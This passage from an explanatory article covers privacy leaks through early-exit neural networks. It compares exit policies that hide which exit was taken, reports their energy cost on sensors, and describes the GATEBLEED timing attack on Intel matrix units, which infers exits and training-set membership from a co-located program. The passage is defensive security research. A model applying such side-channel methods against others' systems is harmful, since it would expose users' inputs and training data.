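| Policy | Attack success relative to random exits | Accuracy lost (points) | Attack success, original digits | Attack success, shifted digits |
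|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1.85× | 0 | 27.4% | 20.1% |
| PCE | 1.12× | 0.3 | 16.9% | 21.1% |
| CGR | 1.02× | 1.7 | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| Random exits | 1.00× | 2.3 | 12.5% | 13.6% |

PCE removes most of the leak with very little loss of performance, but only while new inputs resemble the examples used to set its thresholds. When the owner wanted 75 percent of inputs to stop early, PCE stopped about 73 percent of both the ones and the sevens early among the original digits. Among the shifted digits, it stopped 97 percent of the ones and 55 percent of the sevens early, and the attack succeeded slightly more often than with a single threshold.

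CGR was a much more effective defence, but it still lost about three quarters as much accuracy as random exits did. Under CGR, some difficult inputs stop too early, and some easy ones take up places at the last exit.

### How much the exit policies guarantee

Kannan and colleagues prove that PCE can't guarantee privacy for every sequence of inputs. Each class contains some inputs that stop early and some that don't, so someone could arrange a sequence in which each class has its own recognisable pattern of exits. They built one from pictures of clothes, and the attacker identified 100 percent of PCE's predictions. Such a sequence would be very unlikely to arise by chance. In a more natural test, with blocks of similar inputs, the attack was 1.24 to 1.28 times as successful against PCE as against random exits.

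CGR's mathematical guarantee is weak over long sequences. When *ρ* and *α* are both 0.5, the chance of an early exit is always between 25 and 75 percent, so one decision can change the odds between two classes by a factor of at most 3. Ten decisions could in theory change them by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. In practice, the falling *α* and the limits on exits within each window keep the leak far smaller. Attack results for CGR did not differ significantly from those for random exits, though a test on ten tasks could miss a small difference.

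Neither policy hides everything an attacker might want to learn. PCE equalises exit rates between the classes the network predicts, but inputs from the training data could still exit earlier than other inputs of the same class. A manipulated network could also still separate people by an attribute unrelated to its task.

A client could also send the same image repeatedly under CGR and count how often CGR stops it early. In the example, CGR stops the image more than half the time if PCE would stop it, and less than half the time otherwise. Repeating one image lowers *α*, which makes the two cases harder to tell apart, but a client could keep *α* high by sending images of other classes in between.

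### What the exit policies cost a sensor

The policies use almost no extra energy on a battery-powered sensor. On a Texas Instruments microcontroller, handling a reading locally took about 0.06 millijoules whether the sensor used a single threshold, PCE or CGR. A reading took 31 to 33 millijoules when the sensor sent its intermediate results to the server by Bluetooth.

Sending every reading would hide the exits completely, but it would roughly double energy use if half the readings normally stopped on the sensor, and increase it about tenfold if 90 percent did. The sensor could instead send nothing, but its first exit was only about 83 percent accurate at recognising human activities, while all the adaptive policies averaged more than 87 percent.

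In the Bluetooth test, the attacker identified the main activity in 52 percent of blocks when the network used a single threshold, 18 percent with PCE, and 12 percent with either CGR or random exits. The network's accuracy was 90.2 percent with a single threshold, 89.6 with PCE, 89.2 with CGR and 86.6 with random exits. The test used 500 readings in total, so differences of a percentage point could be due to chance.

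### When equal response times aren't enough

An attacker who shares a processor with the network can sometimes work out which exit the network took, even if every answer takes equally long. GATEBLEED exploits the matrix unit in recent Intel Xeon server processors. When idle, this unit turns off parts of itself in stages. A matrix multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is fully on, and about 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles after increasingly long idle periods. On the processor the researchers tested, 20,000 cycles take about 10 microseconds.

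The attacker runs a small program on the same processor core as the network. After the network has processed an input, the program times a matrix multiplication of its own, which runs fast if the network used the matrix unit recently and slowly if the unit has been idle. The attacker can therefore tell when a network has stopped early, even if it fills the remaining time with ordinary dummy instructions, because the matrix unit enters a low-power state while those instructions run.

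In a six-layer network for handwritten digits with an early exit after the second layer, a timing attack could tell almost perfectly whether an input had left at that exit. The attack was less accurate when the early exit skipped less work. It could distinguish a random early exit from a random full run almost every time when the exit skipped three or four layers, but only 85 percent of the time when the exit skipped two.

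They tested membership inference on a 24-layer language model that could exit after the twelfth layer. The attack was 81 percent accurate on equal numbers of members and non-members. They also report that 89 percent of the examples it flagged were members, but that figure would be 83 percent if the attack found 78 percent of members and wrongly flagged 16 percent of non-members. The model had only 784 training sentences, which a network this large could easily memorise, so the attack might work less well on a model with more training data.

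The attacker doesn't need administrator rights and doesn't have to see the model's answers or time them. But the attacker's program must share a core with the model, so an ordinary internet client can't use this method. Giving each customer separate cores should prevent it. The cloud operator in Tian and colleagues' scenario could easily get access to the core, and the researchers report that the effect is also visible when the matrix unit runs inside Intel SGX.

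They also state that differential privacy doesn't stop the attack, but they report no test of this. If a network is trained with differential privacy, the guarantee extends to everything the network computes from its weights, including its choice of exit. A strong guarantee would therefore also limit membership inference through this channel, though it would usually make the network less accurate. It would not hide which exit the network takes or protect a user's input.

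### Keeping the matrix unit from revealing the exit

The researchers propose either keeping the matrix unit in one power state or resetting it whenever the processor switches between programs. They measured how much power and running time each option adds.

| Defence | Extra power | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the unit fully awake | up to 12% | none |
| Keep it in the first power-saving stage | 8.1% | 2.5% |
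| Keep it in the second power-saving stage | 5% | 11.1% |
| Keep it in the deepest stage | none | 35% |
| Reset it, fewer than 10 switches per second | under 2% | under 2% |
| Reset it, about 1,000 switches per second | 11.6% | 30% |

They consider resetting the unit the most practical option. The attacker's program would then always find it in the same state, whatever the network had done before. Reserving cores for particular programs would also reduce the number of switches and keep the overhead low.

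A compiler could instead add dummy matrix multiplications to the shorter path, so that both paths leave the unit in the same state. This would protect the exit without changing the hardware or the operating system, but the dummy multiplications would use some of the energy the early exit is meant to save.

The researchers discussed the problem with Intel between May 2023 and May 2024 and say that Intel confirmed their findings. One of them works at Intel Labs, which helped fund the research. In June 2024, Lenovo released a firmware update that the researchers describe as a fix for the most serious versions of the attack. According to the slides for *GATEBLEED*, this update and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.5 remove only the two deepest power-saving stages. That stops the unit from leaking data across a network, but the attacks on AI models still work.
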